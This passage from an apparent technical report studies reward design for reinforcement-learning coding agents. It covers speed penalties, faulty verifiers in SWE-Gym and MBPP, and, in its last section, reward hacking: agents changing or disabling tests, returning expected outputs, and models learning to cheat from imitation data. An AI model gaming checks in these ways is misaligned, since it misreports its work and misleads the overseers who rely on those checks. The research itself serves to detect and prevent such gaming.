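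Such penalties can change which behaviour scores best. In an invented example, an agent has 60 minutes to fix a bug that comes with ten hidden tests, of which four fail on the original code and six pass. One attempt takes 48 minutes and fixes the bug completely. Another takes 30 minutes and makes two of the four failing tests pass without breaking anything. In a third, the agent gives up after 3 minutes and changes nothing. The speed bonus is a weight w times the unused share of the hour.

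| Reward | Full fix | Partial fix | Early surrender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if all tests pass | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fraction of tests passed | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| All tests, plus speed bonus with w = 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| All tests, plus speed bonus with w = 1.5 | 1.30 | 0.75 | 1.425 |
| All tests, with speed bonus (w = 0.5) only after a pass | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |

The all-tests reward gives the partial fix the same score as giving up. The fraction-of-tests reward ranks the three outcomes sensibly, but the agent gets 0.6 for doing nothing, because six tests passed before it started. An attempt that made two failing tests pass but broke three others would get only 0.5. A designer can avoid this by giving partial credit only for the four tests that failed at the start, and only if the other six still pass.

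With a small speed bonus, surrendering beats the partial fix. Above a weight of about 1.33, it beats the full fix as well.

Weights below 1.33 aren't safe either, because the agent doesn't know in advance whether it will succeed. If 48 minutes of work lead to a pass with probability p, then at w = 0.5 the expected reward for trying is p + 0.1, while giving up earns 0.475. Giving up is the better policy on any task where the agent's chance of success is below 37.5%, including the tasks it still has most to learn from.

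GRPO makes this worse. In a group of eight failures, the rewards differ only because of the speed bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards cancels the bonus's weight, w, so a bonus with w = 0.01 pushes the agent towards quick failure as strongly as one with w = 0.5.

The simplest remedy is to reward speed only after a pass, as in the last row. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, does something similar in tasks where the agent has to make a library faster. Its reward is c × v, where c is 1 if the library's outputs are still correct and v is 1 if the improvement in speed exceeds that of a reference solution, so making wrong code faster earns no reward. The speed measured here is the library's rather than the agent's, but the same product would work for both.

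### MiniMax-M2's combined reward

MiniMax argues that a single outcome reward is too little for its agents, whose attempts can run to 192,000 tokens and thousands of actions. Its M2 models train on a sum of three rewards at each step t:

r_t = α r_t^process + β r_t^speed + r_t^perf.

The performance term r^perf measures how well the agent did the task. The process term covers conduct along the way, with penalties for mixing languages or writing a malformed tool call, and rewards for well-structured reasoning. The speed term is

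r^speed = h(T_completion / T_baseline),

where T_completion is how long the attempt took, T_baseline is a reference time, and h is a function that falls as the ratio rises. MiniMax measures elapsed time because two attempts that do the same work can differ greatly in duration. An agent that needs five files can open them one after another or all at once, and the speed term favours opening them at once.

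The advantage of an action is the sum of all rewards from that step onwards, minus a baseline. A penalty for a malformed tool call at step 50 therefore lowers the advantage of steps 1 to 50, but not of later steps, which could not have caused the error. Plain GRPO would apply the penalty to every step.

MiniMax adds the three terms, so under the formula as written, a failed attempt can still earn the speed reward. This recreates the problem from the ten-test example unless β is small enough, and MiniMax gives no value for β alongside the formula. The finished models' benchmark results don't show how much the speed term helped, because those models also differ from others in their data, size and training system.

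### Reward per unit of time

A speed bonus requires someone to decide how many points a minute is worth. Tian and Yang derive this price from the agent's own record. Their objective is the reward rate

ρ = expected total reward / expected total time,

and they subtract from each reward what the agent could have earned in the same time at that rate. An attempt with reward r that takes δ seconds gets

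r − ρ̂δ,

where ρ̂ is an estimate of the rate from earlier attempts. The estimate is deliberately optimistic, at the 95th percentile of the plausible values. As the agent improves, its time becomes more expensive. For a simplified problem, Tian and Yang prove that repeating the two steps, choosing the best action at the current price and then updating the price, leads to the best possible rate if the estimates are exact.

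If the rate is 0.008 points per second, for example, a program that scores 0.80 in 100 seconds ends up at 0.80 − 0.80 = 0. One that scores 0.90 in 300 seconds ends up at 0.90 − 2.40 = −1.50, although its predictions are better.

This creates a serious problem with failures. At the best possible rate, even the best policy only breaks even on average. If a failed program simply earned 0 minus the charge for its time, one that crashed after a second would get −0.008, about as good as the best honest work and better than almost everything else. Tian and Yang therefore charge every failure for the full time limit δ_max and subtract a further 10 points:

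- valid result with score s: s − ρ̂δ
- failure: −10 − ρ̂δ_max

With the usual limit of 600 seconds, the crash in the example now gets −10 − 4.8 = −14.8, however quickly it happened.

Tian and Yang tested the method on Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-weight model. In each attempt the model wrote one complete program, and later prompts showed it some of the best earlier programs to improve on. The comparison run used ordinary rewards with the same 10-point penalty, so in the competition tasks the rewards differed only in how they treated time. At equal total running time, the new method's average performance was 19.2% better, excluding the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements. In a task that involved identifying who wrote horror stories, the ordinary agent proposed a large set of decision trees that ran for 13 seconds and reached a prediction error (log loss) of 0.727. The time-aware agent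 proposed a simpler model that took 5 seconds and reached 0.469.

In a second experiment, the agent proposed changes to a program that trains a small language model, aiming to reach a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. With the new method, the final loss was 85.7% further below the target than with the comparison method. This result is harder to attribute to the time penalty, because the two reward formulas also differed in other ways. Both experiments measure progress within a fixed amount of running time, which is what the method optimises. They support using it when experiments are slow and expensive, but don't show that it finds better solutions when time is plentiful.

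### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A reward designer also has to define success, and task instructions leave out much of that definition. The moto bug report never mentioned the exact error message that the tests required. Wang and colleagues found tasks whose instructions were only a few words long or pointed to private Slack conversations, and tests that expected a spelling mistake from the original code. They also note that people often can't state all their expectations until they see a result that violates one. The next section covers how often such gaps lead to wrong rewards.

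Side effects are harder to specify than results because they can occur anywhere. *No Task Fails Every Time* examined a task whose automatic check concerned the status of a change request in an IT system. Three models damaged records in 20 attempts. In 18 of these, they left the status alone but edited other text, such as the description, closing notes or implementation plan, and the check counted every one as a success.

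Comparing the entire database before and after the attempt can reveal such damage, but somebody must then decide which changes were allowed. A normal purchase also alters stock levels and may send an email. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore argues that a task should specify the agent's permissions as well as its goal. These include which object and fields the agent may edit, whether it may notify anyone, and whether the request covers a related record in another program. What the agent may do can depend on the data as well as the wording. "Cancel my meeting with Anna" is clear if there is one such meeting, but unclear if the meeting belongs to a weekly series.

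Fixed checks also work poorly when agents take routes through a task that the checks' writers didn't foresee, as *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) points out. The paper proposes a model-based judge that can inspect the environment directly instead of relying on the agent's account. This judge handles unfamiliar routes more flexibly, but using it reintroduces the errors that model-based judges make.

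### Do fixed verifiers wear out?

Wang and colleagues argue that no fixed reward can stay effective as agents become more capable. They say a good verifier should be practical to use at scale, reflect what the user wants, and be hard to game. Tests scale well and are fairly robust, but they cover only a small part of what users want. Model judges also scale well and cover more, but a strong agent can exploit them. Human experts do well on both coverage and robustness but can't grade millions of attempts. Every practical verifier is therefore a proxy, and training rewards whatever satisfies the proxy, including behaviour the user wouldn't want. A more capable agent either finds more gaps between the proxy and what the user wants or passes every check, in which case the reward no longer separates good work from better work. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers must keep improving the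 verifier alongside the agent.

Their main experiment concerns bug fixing with hidden tests. They added a monitor that searched the full record of each attempt for shortcuts, such as looking up the published fix, and reduced the reward when it found one. At intervals, a model reviewed recent attempts and added new shortcuts to the monitor's list. Across three SWE-bench variants, the share of attempts that passed without a detected shortcut was 40.2% after training without the monitor and 60.5% after training with it. Passes with a detected shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%. (The total share of passes therefore fell, from 68.8% to 61.1%.)

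This is good evidence that hidden tests alone were not enough. It doesn't show that the monitor had to change during training, because Wang and colleagues compared an updated monitor with no monitor at all. A monitor with a fixed list might have done as well. The monitor also defines which passes count as clean, so any shortcut it misses improves the result. Their work on web pages is no more conclusive, because it only shows that one verifier was better than another. Agents trained against judges given only code and still images learned to write ever longer code, while agents trained against the browser-based judge did not.

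Wang and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program behaves in some specified way. The theorem applies equally to weak and strong agents, so it can't explain why a verifier would become less adequate as agents improve. It also doesn't rule out a reliable check for a particular task.

Some fixed verifiers stay useful as the model improves. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for instance, made its large gains in competition mathematics with fixed rules for checking answers. A program that checks formal proofs doesn't need to change when the prover gets stronger, as long as the theorem is stated correctly. If a model solves all its training problems, developers can give it harder ones and keep the same checker. A lack of difficult tasks and a bad verifier can both stop learning, but they are different problems.

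The argument is much more convincing for software and office work, where the verifier checks only part of what the user wants. Even there, experiments are needed to find out how quickly a verifier becomes unreliable. One could train two copies of an agent, one with a frozen monitor and one with an updated monitor, and have people who don't know which is which inspect the successful attempts.

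## What happens when the tests reject good work or accept bad work?

A verifier can produce false negatives, by rejecting correct work, and false positives, by accepting wrong work. The hidden tests of software tasks produce both because programmers usually write them after they have a fix, to stop the bug from returning, and have no reason to think about other people's solutions. The builders of a training collection then check only that the original code fails the tests and the reference fix passes them. This proves that the reward is attainable, but not that every correct fix earns it or that every wrong one misses it.

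SWE-Gym contains examples of tests rejecting good work and accepting bad work. In a task from DVC, a data-versioning tool, a test relies on a private method and a private flag that the bug report doesn't mention, so a correct fix with a different internal design fails. In a task from the data-analysis library pandas, a model's patch passed every test although it ignored one of the function's arguments.

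### An audit of SWE-Gym

To find out how common these errors are, Zhang and colleagues used two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to audit the 2,265 usable tasks in SWE-Gym. For false negatives, the models judged whether each assertion in the fail-to-pass tests (a single check, for instance that a function returns 5) could reject a patch that satisfied the bug report. The researchers did not give the models information about how often anyone had solved the task.

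If either model flagged an assertion, both models wrote a "witness" and ran the tests on it. A witness is a patch that follows the report but differs from the reference fix in the flagged detail. A task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected a witness and the model that wrote it considered it a reasonable reading of the report. Where the two models disagreed or were unsure, they reviewed each other's witnesses and debated. That cleared 171 of the 374 tasks that reached this stage.

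Running the tests proves that they depend on the flagged detail. But a model still judges whether the witness is a fair solution, so two of the researchers labelled a sample of assertions without seeing the models' verdicts. They agreed that 33 of 45 flagged assertions demanded something that neither the report nor the repository settled. Among 30 unflagged assertions, one researcher found three such cases and the other found one. The models therefore flagged too many assertions, but the excess was too small to change the overall result.

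Of the 2,001 tasks whose assertions the models judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a correct fix. About half of these cases involved behaviour not requested in the report. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth.

The errors were concentrated in the tasks that looked hardest. Zhang and colleagues had their untrained 9-billion-weight model attempt each task eight times. In the sample of original tasks they later used for training, 74% of the tasks the model never solved were flawed, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The figures were 68% and 13% when they counted only verdicts that both models upheld, and 61% and 21% when they used labels human annotators had made for a different project. A score of zero out of eight is therefore poor evidence that a task is hard.

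The repairs support the same conclusion. When the researchers added the missing requirement to the bug report, as in the moto task, the untrained model's passes rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight. The average didn't change on unrepaired tasks that they measured again. But only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed all the checks, including one for hints that gave away the solution, and the researchers removed the tasks whose repairs failed.

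To find false positives, they had both models label each passing patch without seeing the tests or the reference fix. A patch counted as wrong only if both models called it incorrect and a script gave the same output on the original code and the reference fix but a different output on the patch. Such a script exposes a regression, where the patch breaks something that used to work. By this rule, 26.1% of 1,854 distinct passing patches were wrong, and the wrong patches occurred at every level of difficulty.

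This figure is probably too low, because it leaves out patches that fix the reported bug only partly, and another 37.3% of the patches had no clear verdict. But the individual verdicts are less certain than those on false negatives. When the two researchers checked 15 of the supposedly wrong patches, one judged ten incorrect and the other twelve.

### Which errors change the model

With GRPO, a wrong reward can mislead the model only if the attempts in its group receive different rewards, because a group with uniform rewards doesn't change the weights. Zhang and colleagues tracked the flawed tasks through three training runs on the original tasks. The 57 flawed tasks that the model had never solved made up 11.1% of all groups but only 0.9% of the groups that changed the weights, so they wasted computation but barely affected what the model learned. The 85 flawed tasks that it sometimes solved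 supplied 19.5% of the groups that changed the weights, or 12.2% counting only verdicts that both models upheld.

One of those 85 tasks shows what a model learns from such groups. The task is to add a warning that the pandas function read_json will stop accepting JSON text passed to it directly. The issue doesn't specify the wording, but the hidden test requires the exact sentence that the pandas developers wrote. In one group of eight attempts, all eight added a warning. Two reproduced the developers' sentence and passed, while four others failed only because of their wording.

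The update therefore made the developers' phrasing more likely and four adequate solutions less likely. This task came up six times across two of the training runs. Eight attempts earned the reward, and fifteen failed only this test. Eleven of those fifteen passed once the researchers removed the check on the message. In the successful attempts, the model may have copied the style of other pandas warnings or reproduced the sentence from its pre-training data, neither of which has much to do with fixing the code.

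In a task from moto, the agent had to go beyond its instructions to earn a reward. The instructions were to make one function return its results in pages, but a test required the same change to a second function that the issue never mentions. In 30 of 40 attempts, the agent made the requested change and received no reward. Only one attempt also changed the second function, and it was the only one rewarded.

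Developers often drop tasks that the model never solves, but this does little to keep flawed tasks from affecting training. On the original tasks, this filter would remove 40% of the flawed tasks but only 4% of the groups of attempts that came from flawed tasks and changed the model's weights. The filter uses only the pass rate, which doesn't show why attempts fail. When Zhang and colleagues trained on a filtered set, the share of groups with no passes fell from 20.7% to 8.3%, which saved computation. Flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved still supplied 19.9% of the groups that changed its weights.

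### Training on audited tasks

Zhang and colleagues collected the 1,087 tasks that remained after the audit into a dataset called SWE-Gym-Verified. To test whether cleaner rewards produce a better agent, they built four training sets of 512 tasks. The first contained original tasks and the second contained audited ones. These two sets had the same number of never-solved tasks and similar pass rates for the untrained model (48.3% and 49.8%). The third was the original set with its never-solved tasks replaced by sometimes-solved ones. The fourth was the audited set with extra tests to guard against false positives. They trained the 9-billion-weight model three times on each set and measured the share of held-out tasks it resolved on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Pro, a newer, similar benchmark.

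| Training set | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% | +1.4 |
| Original tasks, filtered by pass rate | 61.3% | 51.4% | +0.9 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% | +3.9 |
| Audited tasks with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% | +4.5 |

All three training runs on audited tasks gained more (2.8 to 5.1 points) than any of the three on original tasks (0.4 to 2.3). The original set was a fairly strong baseline because only 28% of its tasks were flawed. Its makers had kept that share down by limiting never-solved tasks to 15% of the set, compared with 54% of the pool they drew from.

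The filter result is less certain. One of its three runs ended 5.7 points below the untrained model on SWE-bench Pro. Without that run, the average gain would be 2.3 points, which is more than the original tasks gave. The audited tasks stay at least 1.6 points ahead of the filtered ones no matter which single run is left out. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that auditing beats filtering, but it isn't enough to tell whether filtering helps at all.

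It is also unclear why auditing helped. The amount of signal doesn't explain the gain, because the filtered set had the largest share of groups that changed the weights (70.8%, against 65.9% for the audited set and 61.6% for the original). The quality of the signal might explain it, since the audited set has fewer tasks that penalise correct fixes and its hard tasks are solvable. Those hard tasks supplied 6.9% of the audited set's groups that changed the weights, compared with 2.6% in the original set. The runs can't separate these two possible causes. Rewritten bug reports probably mattered less, because only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had one.

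On a separate set of 100 tasks, training on the original and audited sets gave similar scores for the first 40 rounds. By round 80, the score from training on the original set had fallen to 48.0% from a peak of 52.5% at round 30, while the score from training on the audited set was 53.0%. This is consistent with misleading updates building up gradually, but the evidence comes from one model, one collection of tasks and 80 rounds of training.

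The audit cost at least $1.30 per task in fees for the two models. A cheaper version may do nearly as well, since without any witness, Claude's first rating matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks and GPT's on 95%. Nobody has yet trained an agent on tasks selected that way.

### Random and systematic errors

Earlier theory suggested that training can tolerate many wrong rewards, but this depends largely on whether the errors are random or systematic. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines this distinction precisely. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is correct, whereas a systematic error depends on the question and on what the model wrote.

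Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the random case. Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. A correct attempt then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The baseline removes what the two have in common, leaving the difference

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate = 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

In a simplified model of GRPO, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

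dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear, and errors only slow this down. If J is zero the model learns nothing, and if J is negative it learns to be wrong. Experiments with a 3-billion-weight model that wrote Python programs showed the predicted reversal at J = 0.

The word "gradually" matters here because real training stops after a fixed number of updates. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the scores from these experiments for J = 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. The survey also cites a study in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped, although the theory predicted only slower learning because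 J was still 0.4.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how random errors in test results affect the training of an 8-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 374 short problems from MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they chose at random whether to reverse every test result for that group of attempts. Scores stayed within 1 point of normal training when they reversed results up to 20% of the time, fell about 2 points at 30%, and fell much further at 40%.

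Simple arithmetic explains most of this tolerance. Reversing all the rewards in a group reverses all its advantages, so if this happens with probability q, the average advantage is

(1 − q)A + q(−A) = (1 − 2q)A.

At 20%, the signal keeps 60% of its strength and still points in the right direction. The 1-point figure is uncertain, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse than normal training to 1.8 points better. Errors in single attempts seem to do more damage. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of 10% of individual attempts, the final score was 0.863, compared with 0.884 without errors, though this comes from only two runs.

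They also point out that their errors don't resemble the mistakes a verifier makes consistently. The pandas test makes this kind of mistake, since it rejects the same good warnings every time the model writes them. More attempts would average out a random error, but they reinforce a systematic one like this.

Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of systematic verifier errors on sums of decimal numbers, where the right answer is always known. They built faults into a correct verifier and used it to train two models, one with 1.7 billion weights and one with 7 billion. False negatives mostly delayed learning. Even when the verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first included almost every correct answer, one model learned to reply in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

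This worked because the model had a way around the fault. If a verifier rejects every answer to some kind of question, the model learns nothing from those questions, as with the flawed tasks in SWE-Gym that were never solved. The pandas task is in between. The model can get around the fault, but only by guessing the developers' sentence, and practicing that is unlikely to help it fix the next bug.

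False positives were more harmful in the arithmetic experiments. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models began their replies with that word and kept reasoning mostly correctly, but they stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the models wrote imitation code followed by an invented result, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

Two measurements, both possible before training, account for much of the difference. One is how often the model already produces the trigger t. The other is the conditional advantage

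C(t) = the average of A*(y) over outputs y that contain t,

where A* is the advantage that a correct verifier would give. A frequent trigger with a negative C, which tends to accompany wrong answers, leads to collapse. A frequent trigger with a positive C usually leads to a plateau. A trigger that is both rare and negative tends to die out before the model can exploit it.

The overall error rate is a less reliable guide to how well the model will learn. In one experiment, the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct sum. When it accepted only those on one side of the sum, it made fewer errors at the start, but the model ended up worse, probably because it learned to guess consistently too high or too low. Error rates can also change as the model improves during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but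 only 17% from a strong one.

### False positives in an ordinary test suite

A verifier that rewards a single word is an extreme case. Chuyifei Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied grading errors from MBPP's own tests. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, fixing the question and the criteria before seeing the data.

Half of the runs used the original tests as the reward, about three per problem. The other half used the tests from MBPP+, an extension with about 105 per problem. Each half had five runs, and everything else was the same, including the 250 problems, the 1.5-billion-weight model and the 400 training steps. All the models were scored on 292 held-out problems with the larger kind of test suite, and those trained with the MBPP+ tests finished 0.20 points ahead. The 90% interval runs from 0.42 points behind to 0.74 ahead, well within the 1.5 points that Zhang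 had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss.

The weak tests rewarded bad code. Models trained on them earned 8.37 points more reward during training but did almost no better on held-out problems. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded attempts that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found real bugs in 47.57% of them (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). Most of the others failed for reasons unrelated to the model's code, such as an extra test that rejected correct programs or used an input that the problem doesn't allow. The first version of the audit put the share of real bugs at 68.84%, but this fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests. For two other small models, the shares were 45% and 63%.

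Those bugs apparently did little harm because the untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. The share of false positives among rewarded attempts didn't grow during training. When a group contains both correct programs and false positives, they all get the same reward, so GRPO doesn't favour the false positives. It reinforces only wrong code when every pass in the group is false, which happened in 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass. The gaps in the tests also differ from problem to problem, so a program that wrongly passes the tests for one exercise is of no use on the next, whereas "python" earned a reward every time.

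This evidence is good for small models on short exercises but weak for anything larger. Training raised held-out scores on MBPP by only 2.3 to 2.9 points, so there was little improvement for bad rewards to reduce. Zhang repeated the experiment for 800 steps with two other models of 1 to 1.3 billion parameters and again found no increase in false positives, although a modest increase in one of them could have gone undetected.

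### Why the results on false positives differ

The extra tests in the SWE-Gym experiment made no detectable difference either. Zhang and colleagues turned their scripts for exposing wrong patches into 493 new tests, which covered 143 of the 512 audited tasks. Models trained with these tests earned about 13 points less reward on those tasks, but patches from the earlier runs lost about as much when the researchers regraded them with the new tests. The agents trained with the new tests had hardly adapted to them. Averaged over training, they passed the new tests only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than those from the earlier runs in the two pairs of runs compared.

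Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, found that strengthening the tests produced a better model. They took 17,861 tasks from three collections, all of which had passed the usual check with the reference fix. A language model wrote plausible but wrong patches for each task and ran the tests on them. In 5,351 tasks (30%), at least one wrong patch earned full reward. The researchers strengthened the tests for most of these tasks, then trained two copies of a 4-billion-weight model on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with the stronger ones. The copy trained with the stronger tests resolved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the other never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps.

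| | MBPP | SWE-Gym | Arctic-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (billion weights) | 1.5 | 9 | 4 |
| Training tasks | 250 | 512 | 4,889 |
| Tasks known to have weak tests | 31% | 28% with new tests | 100% |
| Runs with each set of tests | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Held-out effect of stronger tests, in points | +0.2 | −0.1 and +1.1 | at least +3.6 at step 200 |

The table suggests one explanation. Liu and colleagues trained only on tasks they had chosen because the tests were weak, so stronger tests could change the reward on any of them. In the other two experiments, most tasks had tests with no known weakness. The SWE-Gym tests also caught only about a quarter of the false positives in a sample of passing patches, so that experiment evaluated only a partial fix.

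The type of error differed too. The new SWE-Gym tests check whether a patch breaks features that worked before. The stronger Arctic-SWE tests reject patches that fail to fix the reported bug, and an agent that earns rewards for those patches has not done the main part of the task.

A third difference is that Liu and colleagues stop using a task once all eight attempts at it pass. By step 250, they had dropped 40.9% of the tasks with the original tests, compared with 29.0% with the stronger ones. Some of the extra tasks must have been dropped because of false passes, so the model lost practice on bugs it couldn't yet fix. Weak tests wouldn't cause this loss if every task stayed in use. Running the same comparison without dropping tasks would show how much this matters.

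Luck may also explain part of the 3.6-point gap, because the Arctic-SWE comparison used only one run with each set of tests. The gap is large compared with the variation in the SWE-Gym experiment, where the standard deviation between runs on the same training set was 1.0 to 2.1 points on SWE-bench Verified. The run with stronger tests also scored higher at every step where the researchers compared the two, though successive scores from one run aren't independent evidence.

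These results suggest that false positives matter most when they are common, concern the main purpose of the task, and affect which tasks the model practises. None of the studies tested these conditions separately.

### Finding weak verifiers before training

Developers can look for such faults before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted quite well which problems would produce false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 problems would remove about half of the false positives.

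This method needs a second, better test suite. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, instead uses fuzzing, which runs a program on many deliberately awkward inputs to see where it fails. Here the inputs are wrong answers built to look acceptable. In a demonstration with planted faults, a verifier for tool calls checked only that the required fields were present, and it accepted 437 of 500 wrong calls. Adding a check on the tool's name reduced this to 374, and checking the values in the fields reduced it to 187. Further checks on extra fields, duplicate fields and the exact format brought it to zero. Ray designed both the wrong calls and the checks, so reaching zero isn't surprising. The step-by-step counts are more useful because they help a developer decide which check to add first.

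Stricter verifiers can create new false negatives. Ray compared two existing checkers for mathematical answers. The more lenient one, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray considered wrong. The stricter one accepted none of them but could parse only 76% of all the answers, compared with 90% for math-verify. It rejected no correct answers in this small sample, but it might reject correct answers from a model that writes them in less common formats.

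Adding tests to a repository involves the same risk. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the reference fix. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept a new test only if it accepted the reference fix and every passing patch that they hadn't identified as a false positive. Another 81 tasks with known false positives got no new tests, most often because every passing patch other than the reference was wrong, so there was no other correct patch to check a new test against.

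### The same errors in held-out scores

All the software experiments measure progress on benchmarks whose tests come from the same kind of source. People had screened SWE-bench Verified for bad tasks before OpenAI released it in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. As in SWE-Gym, many tasks that looked hard were mislabelled. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken too.

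The tests in these benchmarks can also accept wrong patches. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which an automated attacker that could revise its attempts found wrong patches that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks.

Zhang and colleagues assume that errors in their benchmarks affect all their training sets equally. That may not be quite true, but the likely bias would lead them to understate their main finding, the advantage of training on audited tasks. If training on the original tasks taught the model to guess what a project's developers would write, that habit would also raise its score on a benchmark with similar faults.

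The null result for the extra tests is harder to interpret. Those tests were meant to reduce patches that break other features, but the benchmark tests accept many such patches. An agent that wrote fewer of them wouldn't necessarily score higher. The MBPP experiment largely avoids this problem because it scores held-out programs with the stronger kind of test suite, though the experiment's own audit showed that even those tests sometimes reject correct code.

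## When do agents learn to satisfy the verifier without doing the task?

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets around the course. The agent learned to ignore the finish line and circle through the same few targets repeatedly. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting reward by satisfying the verifier without doing the task as intended.

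An agent hacks its reward when it works on passing the check instead of doing the task. It might find the expected outputs and return them, or change the tests so that they always pass. A buggy patch that passes weak tests also earns an undeserved reward, but the agent that wrote it may have been trying to fix the bug. Unlike most bugs, a way of disabling the tests may work on every task that runs them the same way.

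### How a shortcut spreads through training

For training to make a shortcut more common, the agent has to try it at least occasionally, the verifier has to accept it, and it has to succeed more often than honest work. A version of the earlier one-weight example shows how these conditions combine. Suppose the agent takes the shortcut with probability s, the verifier accepts the shortcut with probability a, and an honest attempt passes with probability h. The pass rate is

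J = s a + (1 − s) h.

If one weight θ sets s through the same curve as in that example, the slope of the pass rate with respect to θ is

dJ/dθ = s(1 − s)(a − h).

If the verifier rejects the shortcut more often than it rejects honest work, a − h is negative and training suppresses the shortcut. If instead the shortcut always passes and honest attempts pass 30% of the time, the slope is 0.0007 when the agent takes the shortcut once in a thousand attempts, 0.063 at one in ten and 0.175 at one in two. Hacking can therefore stay almost invisible for much of a training run and then quickly become dominant.

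More attempts also give an agent more chances to find a shortcut. Each of the SWE-Gym runs described earlier included 10,240 attempts, so a shortcut with a one-in-10,000 chance per attempt would turn up about once, and one with a 1% chance about a hundred times.

GRPO reinforces shortcuts most strongly on hard tasks. If seven honest attempts fail and one shortcut passes, the shortcut gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. If the agent already solves the task every time, a shortcut that passes gets an advantage of zero. Once almost every attempt uses the shortcut, whole groups pass, and GRPO gives the agent no signal to return to honest work.

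Exploitable verifiers are common. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks, in which three leading models were explicitly told to look for exploits. They found at least one in 22% of the tasks, and in 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a catalogue of such exploits, draws on more than 40,000 adversarial trials. The models in both papers were trying to cheat, so the figures show how many tasks can be exploited rather than how often an ordinary agent would exploit them.

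### Selecting old shortcuts and finding new ones

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a task that distinguishes passing the check from solving the problem. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, but it can also edit the files that state the problem and check the answer. The reward depends on the check and on the answer's format. A separate calculation, not used in training, shows whether the expression is correct.

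When Khalifa and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to eight small open models, only two learned to hack. The other six got better at the arithmetic. The researchers then trained these six to imitate 15,599 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and repeated the reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the check, so o4-mini cheated in about 1.2% of the examples (fewer than 200). Several of the six then started to hack within 100 updates, including Qwen2.5-7B, which ended up hacking in 96% of attempts. Llama 3.1-8B still hardly ever hacked.

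Another experiment held the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that showed cheating. Hacking started later when the share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%. Reinforcement learning here seems mainly to have amplified a habit the models had already learned by imitation. Some models also stopped giving correct solutions as their hacking increased.

Knowing how to cheat isn't enough, though, because ordinary training can spread only the shortcuts that an agent takes unasked. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. EleutherAI tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to. It then fine-tuned larger models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look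 for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

More capable models can discover shortcuts without hints. In 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, on a varied set of exploitable coding environments. Both models learned to hack without any hints, and they also hacked more often in unfamiliar environments than they had before training. In one training environment, the researchers had made the tests hard to evade so that each task would need its own trick, but GPT-OSS found a single way to disable the checks across all the tasks.

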